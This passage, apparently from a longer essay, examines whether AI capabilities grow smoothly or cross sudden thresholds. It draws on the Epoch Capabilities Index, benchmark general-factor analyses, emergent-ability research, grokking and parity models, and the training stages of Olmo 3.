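A graded scale does not prove that what it measures is continuous. Systems at levels 1 and 2 do jobs fixed by their designers, while those at level 3 take instructions from users, so there could still be a break between levels 2 and 3. The levels are so coarse that ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share one, although Claude could operate a computer and carry out much longer sequences of actions. Someone also has to decide what counts as a domain. A model that drafts contracts well but argues cases badly has half-mastered one domain if law counts as a single domain, but has mastered one and failed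 another if drafting and arguing count separately.

The theory behind AIXI avoids these choices by defining generality as performance across all computable problems, but nobody can compute this measure or run AIXI.

### Where the pass mark goes

The standard can cause even more trouble than the list of tasks. In the invented scores below, an examiner has marked four successive versions of an assistant out of 100 on ten tasks.

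| Task | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a letter | 64 | 70 | 76 | 82 |
| Summarise a report | 61 | 68 | 75 | 82 |
| Answer a complaint | 57 | 65 | 73 | 81 |
| Write a short program | 53 | 63 | 73 | 83 |
| Explain a tax rule | 51 | 61 | 71 | 81 |
| Solve a physics problem | 42 | 55 | 68 | 81 |
| Read a chart | 36 | 51 | 66 | 81 |
| Plan a journey | 27 | 45 | 63 | 81 |
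| Book a hotel online | 12 | 35 | 58 | 81 |
| Edit a film | 6 | 31 | 56 | 81 |
| **Tasks at 60 or above** | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| **Tasks at 80 or above** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The score on each task rises at its own steady rate, and the average rises by 13.5 points with each version. With a pass mark of 60, the range of tasks the assistant passes widens gradually. With a pass mark of 80, it passes none until version 4, when it suddenly appears to become general. With a pass mark of 30, version 2 already counts as fully general.

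The jump at 80 may still matter in practice. If a travel agency cannot use work that scores below 80, it can use none of the earlier versions but can use version 4 for everything, and its staff might be unprepared for such a sudden change. But the jump is not evidence of an internal threshold, because the change from version 3 to version 4 is the same size as the two changes before it. Marking a long answer as wholly right or wholly wrong can create a similar jump within a single task.

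### One number for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale with no pass mark, produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines the results of 41 tests, and models score higher by doing better on harder tests. Epoch AI wanted a common scale because individual tests quickly stop being useful for comparing models. At first no model can answer the questions, and a few years later every new model can answer nearly all of them.

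Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. Each model has one number, its capability *C*. Each test has two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A logistic curve, which looks like a stretched letter S, links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4. One is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles and a forerunner of the ARC-AGI-3 games, with a slope of 0.21. The other is WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with a slope of 0.08. For a model with a capability of 150, the calculation for ARC-AGI runs as follows:

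- C − D = 150 − 145.4 = 4.6
- α × 4.6 = 0.21 × 4.6 ≈ 0.97
- expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.97)) ≈ 1 / 1.38 ≈ 72%

The same model should score only 59% on WeirdML. At a capability of 145, it would have scored just under 50% on both.

A model must gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do so on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, roughly the pace of the leading models since late 2024, that takes eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. The same models' progress would therefore look like a leap to someone who followed only ARC-AGI, but steady to someone who followed only WeirdML. The difference comes from how the tests' makers chose their questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty make a test very sensitive to progress, but only within a narrow range.

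A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores, without using release dates or training budgets. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other values are set relative to those two. The scale has no maximum, and a model's score can shift a little when new results come in.

### The trend and the records of 2026

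In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has since risen steadily by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. In another analysis, Epoch AI dated the change a little earlier, with growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In both analyses, the best score began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared, but it did not jump suddenly.

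Even the acceleration is somewhat uncertain. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data that contained no accelerations, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The time horizon, a separate measure based on the length of tasks a model can complete, also shows an acceleration in 2024, which makes a false detection less likely here.

Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026 with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro (ProPakistani, 2026). That lead means little, since Epoch's margins of error can be several points wide. GPT-6 Astra later reached 169, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026. The record rose 13 points in about five months, which would have taken nearly a year at the earlier pace.

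For comparison, GPT-4 scored 122 in March 2023, and Globaia counts 12 times since then that the record has passed from one laboratory to another. If one laboratory had crossed a sharp threshold before the others, it might have gotten well ahead of them, but so far none has done so for long. They could all have crossed it at about the same time, though.

The index is less useful for comparing assistants with narrow systems. AlphaGo has no score because it cannot attempt the tests. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, even a model that can attempt them may score low despite excelling in its specialism. The smooth line from 122 to 174 therefore shows progress among general assistants but does not measure the gap between AlphaGo and the first of them.

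The index also doesn't measure breadth directly. Two models could both score 150 even if one is fairly good at everything and the other is superb at mathematics but poor with images. Ho and colleagues say that no single number fully describes a model, and they use one for simplicity. It still works quite well, since the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average across tests with more than 40 results.

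The formula's errors vary by developer. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch now publishes separate indices for software and mathematics, and models can compare differently on these than on the main index. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 was two points behind Fable 5 on the main index but level with it on software.

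### How much one number captures

Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in a table of scores a single number can capture. In a table with a row for each pupil and a column for each exam, the first principal component is a weighted total of each pupil's marks, with the weights chosen to spread the pupils out most. If pupils who do well in physics also tend to do well in French and history, this total captures most of the differences between them. The second component is another weighted total, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. It might count science marks positively and language marks negatively, which would separate pupils who are stronger in science from those who are stronger in languages.

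The usual summary is the first component's share of the variance, which is a measure of how much the marks differ between pupils. Suppose there are *K* tests, all on the same scale, and every pair has the same correlation *r*. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of marks rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Then, as long as *r* is not negative,

first component's share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

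When four tests all correlate with one another at 0.9, the first principal component explains 92.5% of their variance. It would explain 25% even if the tests were unrelated, so using only a few tests inflates the share. With 40 tests, the share is close to the correlation itself.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this analysis to the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it resembles an overall average. This is a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation between models. Epoch AI's correlations between individual tests also support a general factor. The median was 0.79 for pairs of tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore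 almost as good a guide to its rank in programming as to its rank on another mathematics test.

The second component was small and of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so the component was named "Claudiness".

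### Deep and contingent worlds

Two different situations could produce a general factor. In what Epoch calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers fund all of that work.

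Training an AI system for one task has sometimes made it good at others, but not always. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go without gaining any other skill. Early language models had only learned to predict the next word, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Test scores can show a strong general factor even when no general ability underlies them. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about human intelligence in 1916, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same debate to AI. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. With 40 such tests, the first component explains about 51% of the variance, which is roughly what Epoch found.

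So the general factor cannot settle the question, and the other evidence is weak. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and long tasks and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be odd if one ability governed everything, although such training might also improve other skills. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge developed with Claude in 2026 shows that the weakness in mathematics did not last. A deeper ability may have grown, or Anthropic may have started spending on mathematics.

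As a better test, Epoch suggests finding an unusual task that no model has trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is hard to do because outsiders do not know what the models have trained on.

In a purely contingent world, a general assistant would be a very large collection of narrow skills, and it would differ from AlphaGo mainly in how many it had. A developer could keep a model from becoming good at designing pathogens by not training it in that skill. In a deep world, the model would acquire that skill along with its others, and developers would need some other way to control it. The single underlying ability in a deep world might appear suddenly, creating a sharp threshold, but it could just as well grow by degrees.

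### A general factor that may be shrinking

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the general factor changes over time. Krakauer grouped the models by release date and analysed each group separately. The main comparison uses four tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs.

| Release dates | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
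|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, all the laboratories were building larger models and training them on more data in 2023, so their models differed mainly in how far this scaling had gone. Later the laboratories began to specialise. Reasoning models, for example, improved more on problems that need a long search for the answer than on problems that need wide knowledge. If this is correct, models became more capable while a single dimension became less important in describing how they differ.

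The last row of the table is very weak evidence. Four models are too few for a statistical test, as Krakauer acknowledges, and one unusual model could change the result. The fall could also have occurred because the best models were close to full marks on the easier tests by late 2024. When all the scores are between 94 and 97, the differences between them are largely noise, which does not correlate from one test to another.

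A second comparison is more reliable. It adds GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and includes seven models in each of the first two periods. The share fell from 92% in the first period to 77% in the second. Seven models per period is still a small sample, but this fall happened before reasoning models arrived, so reasoning models cannot have caused it.

Differences in release date also make test scores correlate, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything, even if the tests have nothing else in common. When Krakauer pooled 19 models from different years, the first component explained 90% of the variance. It still explained 77% after Krakauer subtracted the steady improvement over time from each test. Most of the general factor therefore reflects something other than newer models being better.

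Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, such as one between knowledge and programming. After removing the first component from the five tests, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the method itself may produce most of this effect. When the five weights are almost equal, as they were here, removing the first component is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model above its own average on one test must be below it on others. With five tests of equal spread, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25.

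A strong general factor also doesn't show that the systems tested are general. If twenty chess engines of varying strength were tested on openings, tactics and endgames, the strong engines would probably beat the weak ones on all three. The first component would then account for nearly all the variance, even though the engines could only play chess. A group of assistants that could do every task, all equally well, would have no general factor because their scores would not differ. In human intelligence tests, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, compared with 92% for the models of 2023, but this doesn't show that those models had a wider range than people.

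For the same reason, the general factor is weak evidence about internal thresholds. The leading models' scores would have risen together whether every model had gained a new planner in the same year or every laboratory had bought more computers.

### Paid work

Most of the tests in these studies are exams or set exercises. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, instead tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the percentage of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. This is a high pass mark, like the 80 in the invented table, so an abrupt jump in the score would not have been surprising.

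The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 gave scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The increase from 2.5% to 21% is about as large in percentage points as the increase from 21% to 41.3%, but on the logistic curve that Epoch uses, it takes more than twice as much extra capability, because a model's score barely rises above zero until its capability nears the test's difficulty.

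The share of projects the agents completed rose through intermediate values instead of jumping from almost none to almost all, as one would expect if projects differ in difficulty and ability grows gradually. This is evidence against the simplest kind of threshold, where a system suddenly becomes able to do most kinds of work, but not against an internal change whose effects take time to appear.

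The increase was still very fast. A company that reviewed its safeguards every autumn would have planned in 2025 for agents that completed one project in 40. By the next autumn, it would have had to plan for agents that could complete two in five.

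## Why smooth training can produce sudden abilities

A freelance project has many steps, and one bad mistake can spoil the result. For that reason alone, a small improvement in an agent can steeply increase the number of projects it completes.

Suppose a job has ten steps and an agent gets each step right with probability *p*. If the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the job, the agent succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰. That is 11% when *p* is 0.80, 35% when it is 0.90 and 90% when it is 0.99.

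The same reasoning gives the length of job that the agent completes half the time. If that length is *H* steps, then *p*ᴴ = 0.5, so

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693, even though a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

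Sinha, Arun and colleagues derived this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), then measured how far language models get on a long job made of easy steps. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most of the models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best of the seven models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant *p* of about 0.955 would produce that result, but the model's accuracy at the start was well above 0.955.

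Accuracy fell as the job went on, partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If *p* is constant, those results correspond to accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per step. Such small differences would be hard to detect by testing single steps.

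Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where an agent can also notice a mistake and go back. If an agent with a *p* of 0.99 learns to catch and repair nine mistakes in ten, its effective accuracy becomes 0.999 and it can do jobs ten times as long.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Arguments about sudden abilities in language models go back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They compared models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a test of short sums, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then improved sharply. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects,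 models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced most of these jumps to the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets a mark only if every digit is right. As the model's accuracy on each digit rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, its score goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. The average number of wrong digits, by contrast, falls in a straight line from 2.5 to 0.5. Multiple-choice marking can distort progress even more. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no marks to full marks.

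More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, came from one of these two ways of marking. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the jumps disappeared. The small models could also solve some sums, but too few to show up on a short test. A model that solves one sum in a thousand will probably get none right on a test of a hundred. When the test had more questions, every model scored above chance.

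Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing marking can hide gradual improvement, though they doubted that this was the whole explanation. These jumps can still matter to users, such as the travel agency that needs work scoring at least 80, but they are not evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Later work found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Du and colleagues in which abilities appeared once a model's pretraining loss fell to a threshold, even on continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that scoring explains only some of the reported jumps.

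Part of the explanation is luck. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing marking with a continuous measure of error.

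Larger models were more likely to be in the successful group, and this likelihood rose gradually with size. Suppose that 30% of models succeed at one size, 45% at the next, then 60% and 75%. A laboratory that trains one model of each size could see two failures followed by two successes, and may conclude that the ability needs a model of the third size, even though 30% of models of the smallest size have it.

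There was also a real threshold, but it came earlier. No model succeeded until the network had three layers, and successful models then appeared abruptly, well before most random seeds produced one. For control, this means that a test of one small model is weak evidence of what another model of the same size can do. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model. They randomised the last part of a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights and retrained it 80 times on the same mixture of news and exam questions. Some copies learned to answer in multiple-choice format, while others did not. A model three times as large learned the format every time.

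Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears suddenly. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, with ten random seeds for each of five sizes. One task was to continue a number sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The probability of the right answer stayed tiny for thousands of training steps, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing of this jump varied with the seed, and it came earlier on average in larger models.

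The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words affect the next prediction. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy just after the jump and imposed them on the copy just before it. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could, so it had mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

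This is good evidence that an internal change can be quick and can cause a jump. However, the tasks were very narrow, and the largest model had only 410 million weights. Training ran for 143,000 steps, and most of the saved copies were 1,000 steps apart, so "quick" here means within 1,000 steps.

### Progress that the loss does not show

The loss can drop suddenly even when the network changes gradually, as in an artificial task called sparse parity. The network receives a string of, for example, 32 zeros and ones, and must learn which three positions matter. The answer is "odd" or "even", depending on the number of ones in those three positions. Finding only two of them doesn't help, because the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and decides the answer. Only one of the 4,960 possible sets of three positions is useful.

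*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) studies networks learning to tell whether a few fixed positions in a string of bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly. During the flat period, training gradually strengthens the network's response to the right positions, but the loss barely changes until that response is strong. The paper's mathematical analysis rules out the explanation that training searches at random until it finds those positions.

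A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a skill's strength starts at 0.001, full strength is 1, and the loss is the square of the shortfall. If the strength grows tenfold every hour, it reaches 0.01 after one hour and 0.1 after two. By then the strength has grown a hundredfold, but the loss has fallen only from about 1.00 to 0.81. Most of the drop in loss comes in the third hour, when the skill reaches full strength.

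Grokking is a related delay between getting the training examples right and handling new ones. In the standard experiment, a network learns addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. It soon answers all the sums in its training set correctly but stays near chance on the others. If training continues long enough, its accuracy on new sums rises sharply.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's method, which uses trigonometry, and then looked for traces of it in copies saved earlier in training. The method had developed gradually alongside the memorised answers. The score on new sums jumped when the method was complete and training removed the memorised answers. Training penalised large weights, so it favoured the general method, which needed less weight than a long list of answers.

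The network gradually replaced its lookup table with a procedure. Ruthenis's idea that a general planner could go from weak to superhuman within a few training steps goes well beyond this finding. The experiments also used tiny sets of examples that the network saw many times, and researchers have not shown that the measurements carry over to large language models.

### Many drops that add up to a smooth curve

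Multitask sparse parity offers an explanation of how a large language model's training loss can fall smoothly even if its skills arrive suddenly. The network now has to learn many separate parity puzzles, each with its own relevant positions, and extra input bits indicate which puzzle to solve. Some puzzles appear much more often than others.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out a simplified version exactly. If *f* is how often a skill appears in the training data, *r* is its initial strength as a fraction of full strength, and *c* is a constant that depends on the speed of learning, then after training time *T*

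strength = 1 / (1 + (1/r − 1) × e^(−c × f × T))

This is an S-shaped curve. It reaches one half when *T* = ln(1/r − 1) / (c × f), so a skill that appears a tenth as often takes ten times as long to learn.

Now suppose that the *k*th most common skill appears with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^1.6. If the network half-learns the most common skill after one day, it half-learns the next four after about 3, 6, 9 and 13 days. The drops get further and further apart, and each one matters less to the total because the skill is rarer. The total loss follows from three steps:

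- By time *T*, the network has learned roughly the *n* most common skills, where *n* is proportional to *T*^(1/1.6).
- The skills it has not learned make up a share of the data proportional to 1/*n*^0.6.
- The loss is therefore proportional to 1/*T*^(0.6/1.6), or 1/*T*^0.375.

Each doubling of the training time then cuts the loss by about 23%. This is a power law, the kind of smooth curve developers see when they train large models. Nam and colleagues also trained a real two-layer network on five puzzles. After they fitted one constant using a single skill, the formula predicted when the other skills would appear.

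The model assumes that skills are independent, which *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes as one of its main limitations. But there is some direct evidence of hidden drops in loss in language models. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the loss by training example and by the direction in which the weights were moving. For a model learning to add three-digit numbers, this showed when it learned to carry a digit, which the ordinary loss curves had hidden. They also found hidden breakthroughs in a model trained on English.

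A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence against internal thresholds. It is better evidence against a single very large step that improves most predictions at once, because that would show up in the total loss.

### Skills that combine

The parity model treats skills separately, but much of what people want from a general assistant involves combining them. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) propose a model in which combining skills produces a threshold. They treat skills as points and link two skills when they appear together often enough in the training text. More compute allows training on more text, which adds links. A language model can combine any skills that a chain of links connects.

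Random networks of this kind have a well-known threshold at an average of one link per point. Below it, the network consists of small, separate clusters, and above it a single giant cluster forms. If points average *c* links each, the giant cluster contains a share *s* of them, where *s* = 1 − e^(−c × s). The table applies this to a very large number of skills, and to tasks that each need five randomly chosen skills.

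| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the largest cluster | Share of five-skill tasks the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

As the number of links per skill rises from 1.1 to 3, the model goes from doing almost no five-skill tasks to doing about three quarters of them, without learning any new skills. Even this increase is continuous, because the cluster starts from nothing at the threshold and then grows quickly.

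The result depends on the strong assumption that if the training text combines skill A with B, and B with C, the model can combine A with C. A system that has read French poetry and French contracts could then write a contract in verse. That may be true of some skills, but it is doubtful as a general rule. Nayak and Varshney also assume that a model must have learned the simpler skills an advanced skill requires, and that advanced skills need more shared examples before they link up. They therefore predict several rises with plateaus in between, because different levels of skill can cross their thresholds at different times.

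They contrast their model with an earlier one by Arora and Goyal, which has no threshold. In Arora and Goyal's model, the number of skills a system can combine at a given error rate grows slowly with the system's size. Both are theories about how skills might work, and choosing between them would require measuring the links in a real system.

### When small steps could coincide

Many small steps look like one large one only if they happen at nearly the same time. In the parity model, that requires skills that are about equally common and equally hard. But in language, a few words and constructions are very common and most are rare, which would spread the steps out. Dependence between skills spreads them out further. Kangaslahti and colleagues point out that if one concept depends on another, the two must appear at different times. In a version of the parity task by Michaud and colleagues,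 networks learned the simple puzzles before their combination. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues add in *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) that smaller initial weights move the steps further apart.

The jumps that Wei and colleagues collected also occurred at widely different amounts of training compute. One appeared at about 10²⁰ operations and another at 2.5 × 10²⁴, more than 20,000 times as many. They came from different families of models, which accounts for some of the spread, but nothing suggests a common threshold.

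Many abilities could appear at the same time if they all lack the same component. Suppose a hundred abilities each need some knowledge of their own and one component that they all use. If training produces the shared component last, all hundred abilities appear at once. Ruthenis's general planner would be such a component.

The closest known example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current words and copies what came next. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, induction heads formed in one group of models after training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion words or word fragments. In the same period, the models became much better at using the earlier part of a long text. When researchers changed the design so that the heads could form more easily, the improvement came sooner, which suggests that the heads caused it. A single mechanism can therefore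 improve many predictions, although the total loss showed only a small bump. The heads also formed early, when the models had little knowledge for them to use. A shared component that formed late, in a model that already knew a lot, could have a much larger effect, but none of these studies found one.

Several changes do sometimes happen together. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output changed abruptly at the same time. But those measures include word length and vocabulary, which are closely related, so one modest change could have affected them all.

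Abilities also share a need for reliability. If an agent's accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, it can start to complete jobs of a few hundred steps in law, accounting and programming alike. This would produce a single large jump only if most valuable jobs were about the same length or accuracy rose very suddenly. Otherwise agents would manage shorter jobs first, which is consistent with how scores on the Remote Labor Index have passed through intermediate values.

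Users can also get many skills at once that the network learned one by one. In the parity example, ten times as much training teaches the network about 4.2 times as many skills. If a developer releases a model with 100 skills and then trains its successor for ten times as long, users get about 320 new skills on the day it is released. This kind of jump is the easiest to manage because the developer can test copies saved during training. But the testers need to know which skills to look for, and they can't work that out from the total loss.

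Predicting a skill before it appears is harder. Researchers found almost all the known early signs inside networks by looking back after they knew the result, as in the work on grokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one method, by Snell and colleagues, for predicting abilities in advance. They fine-tuned small models on a task, measured how much sooner the ability appeared with more fine-tuning, and used the trend to predict whether larger models would have it without fine-tuning. The method worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute, so a developer planning a tenfold increase would still have to test along the way.

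## What changes when the task is given as an instruction

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant in stages. If a threshold separates narrow systems from assistants, a model presumably crosses it at one of these stages.

### From text predictor to assistant

Large companies publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released the data, code and intermediate copies of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process. The larger model has 32 billion weights, and its training took about 56 days on 1,024 chips.

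Pretraining took about 44 of those days and used 5.5 trillion words and word fragments from sources such as web pages and academic papers. A model at the end of pretraining can already do many tasks, but the user has to present each one as the beginning of a document. If the text lists English words with their French translations but leaves out the last translation, the model will probably supply it. The task comes from the text, without any designer having chosen translation as the model's job.

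Practical skills can build up gradually during pretraining. *How2Everything* (2026) tested saved copies of an older model, OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, on writing step-by-step instructions like those in online how-to guides. Its score was 0.09 near the start, 4.74 a tenth of the way through, 7.66 at 40% and 10.43 at the end.

The next stage, called midtraining, is short. The method is the same, but the developers choose the text to strengthen particular skills, such as mathematics and programming. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, midtraining added less than 2% to the total amount of text, yet the average score on mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8. The OLMo 2 model's how-to score doubled to 22.29. The abrupt change was in the choice of text, and the developers knew exactly when they made it, although the results would look like capability jumps if plotted against the amount of training.

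Olmo 3's midtraining text also includes instruction-response pairs and written-out reasoning. So the team began turning the model into an assistant before they had finished the base model, the text predictor that later stages start from.

Fine-tuning on instructions produces the change users would notice most. A base model that receives the question "How do I descale a kettle?" may continue with five more household questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. After fine-tuning, it answers the question. Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so this large change in behaviour comes from a small change in method.

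OpenAI made this approach famous in 2022 with InstructGPT. The company fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses that people had written, then asked people to rank the model's replies. It trained a second network to predict the rankings and used those predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. People preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model almost certainly contained less knowledge, but it was better at treating a user's text as a request.

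After fine-tuning, the Olmo team used preference tuning and finally reinforcement learning. Preference tuning trains the model on pairs of replies, making the better one more likely relative to the worse. The table gives scores for the 32-billion-weight version that reasons before it answers.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | After 2,300 steps |
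|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Chat replies (AlpacaEval) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Reinforcement learning doubled the score for following precise instructions but hardly affected general knowledge, and the quality of chat replies fell. Performance was still improving when the team ran out of computing power. None of this suggests that a single step turned a predictor into an assistant.

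Developers can then connect the model to tools. Some of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data trains it to make function calls, in which the model writes a request in a fixed format, other software carries it out, and the result comes back as more text. The network still generates text one word at a time, but that text can now cause other software to delete a file or pay an invoice. Connecting a tool is a clear step that people take deliberately and can reverse. How long a job the model can then finish depends largely on its accuracy at each step, which can improve gradually.

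### How much the later stages add

Reinforcement learning would be a better candidate for a threshold if it gave models abilities that their base models lacked entirely. One way to check is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Suppose reinforcement learning then raises that 2% rate to 80%. A user who asks once will think the model has gained a new ability, while a researcher who asks a hundred times will see little change.

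Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reviews the evidence for and against the view that reinforcement learning draws out abilities a base model already has. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models often caught up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both had enough attempts. Other researchers trained models on two separate operations and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them to combine the two. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) supports the view that the abilities are already there. It presents a better way of choosing among a base model's possible outputs, which nearly matched reinforcement learning on the kinds of task used in training but needed extra computation for each answer.

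In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) examined the models' activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a network runs. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's written reasoning into 5 to 15 types. For each type, they searched for a direction in the base model's activations that would make it produce that type of sentence. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer and the reasoning model determined only when to push the activations and in which direction.

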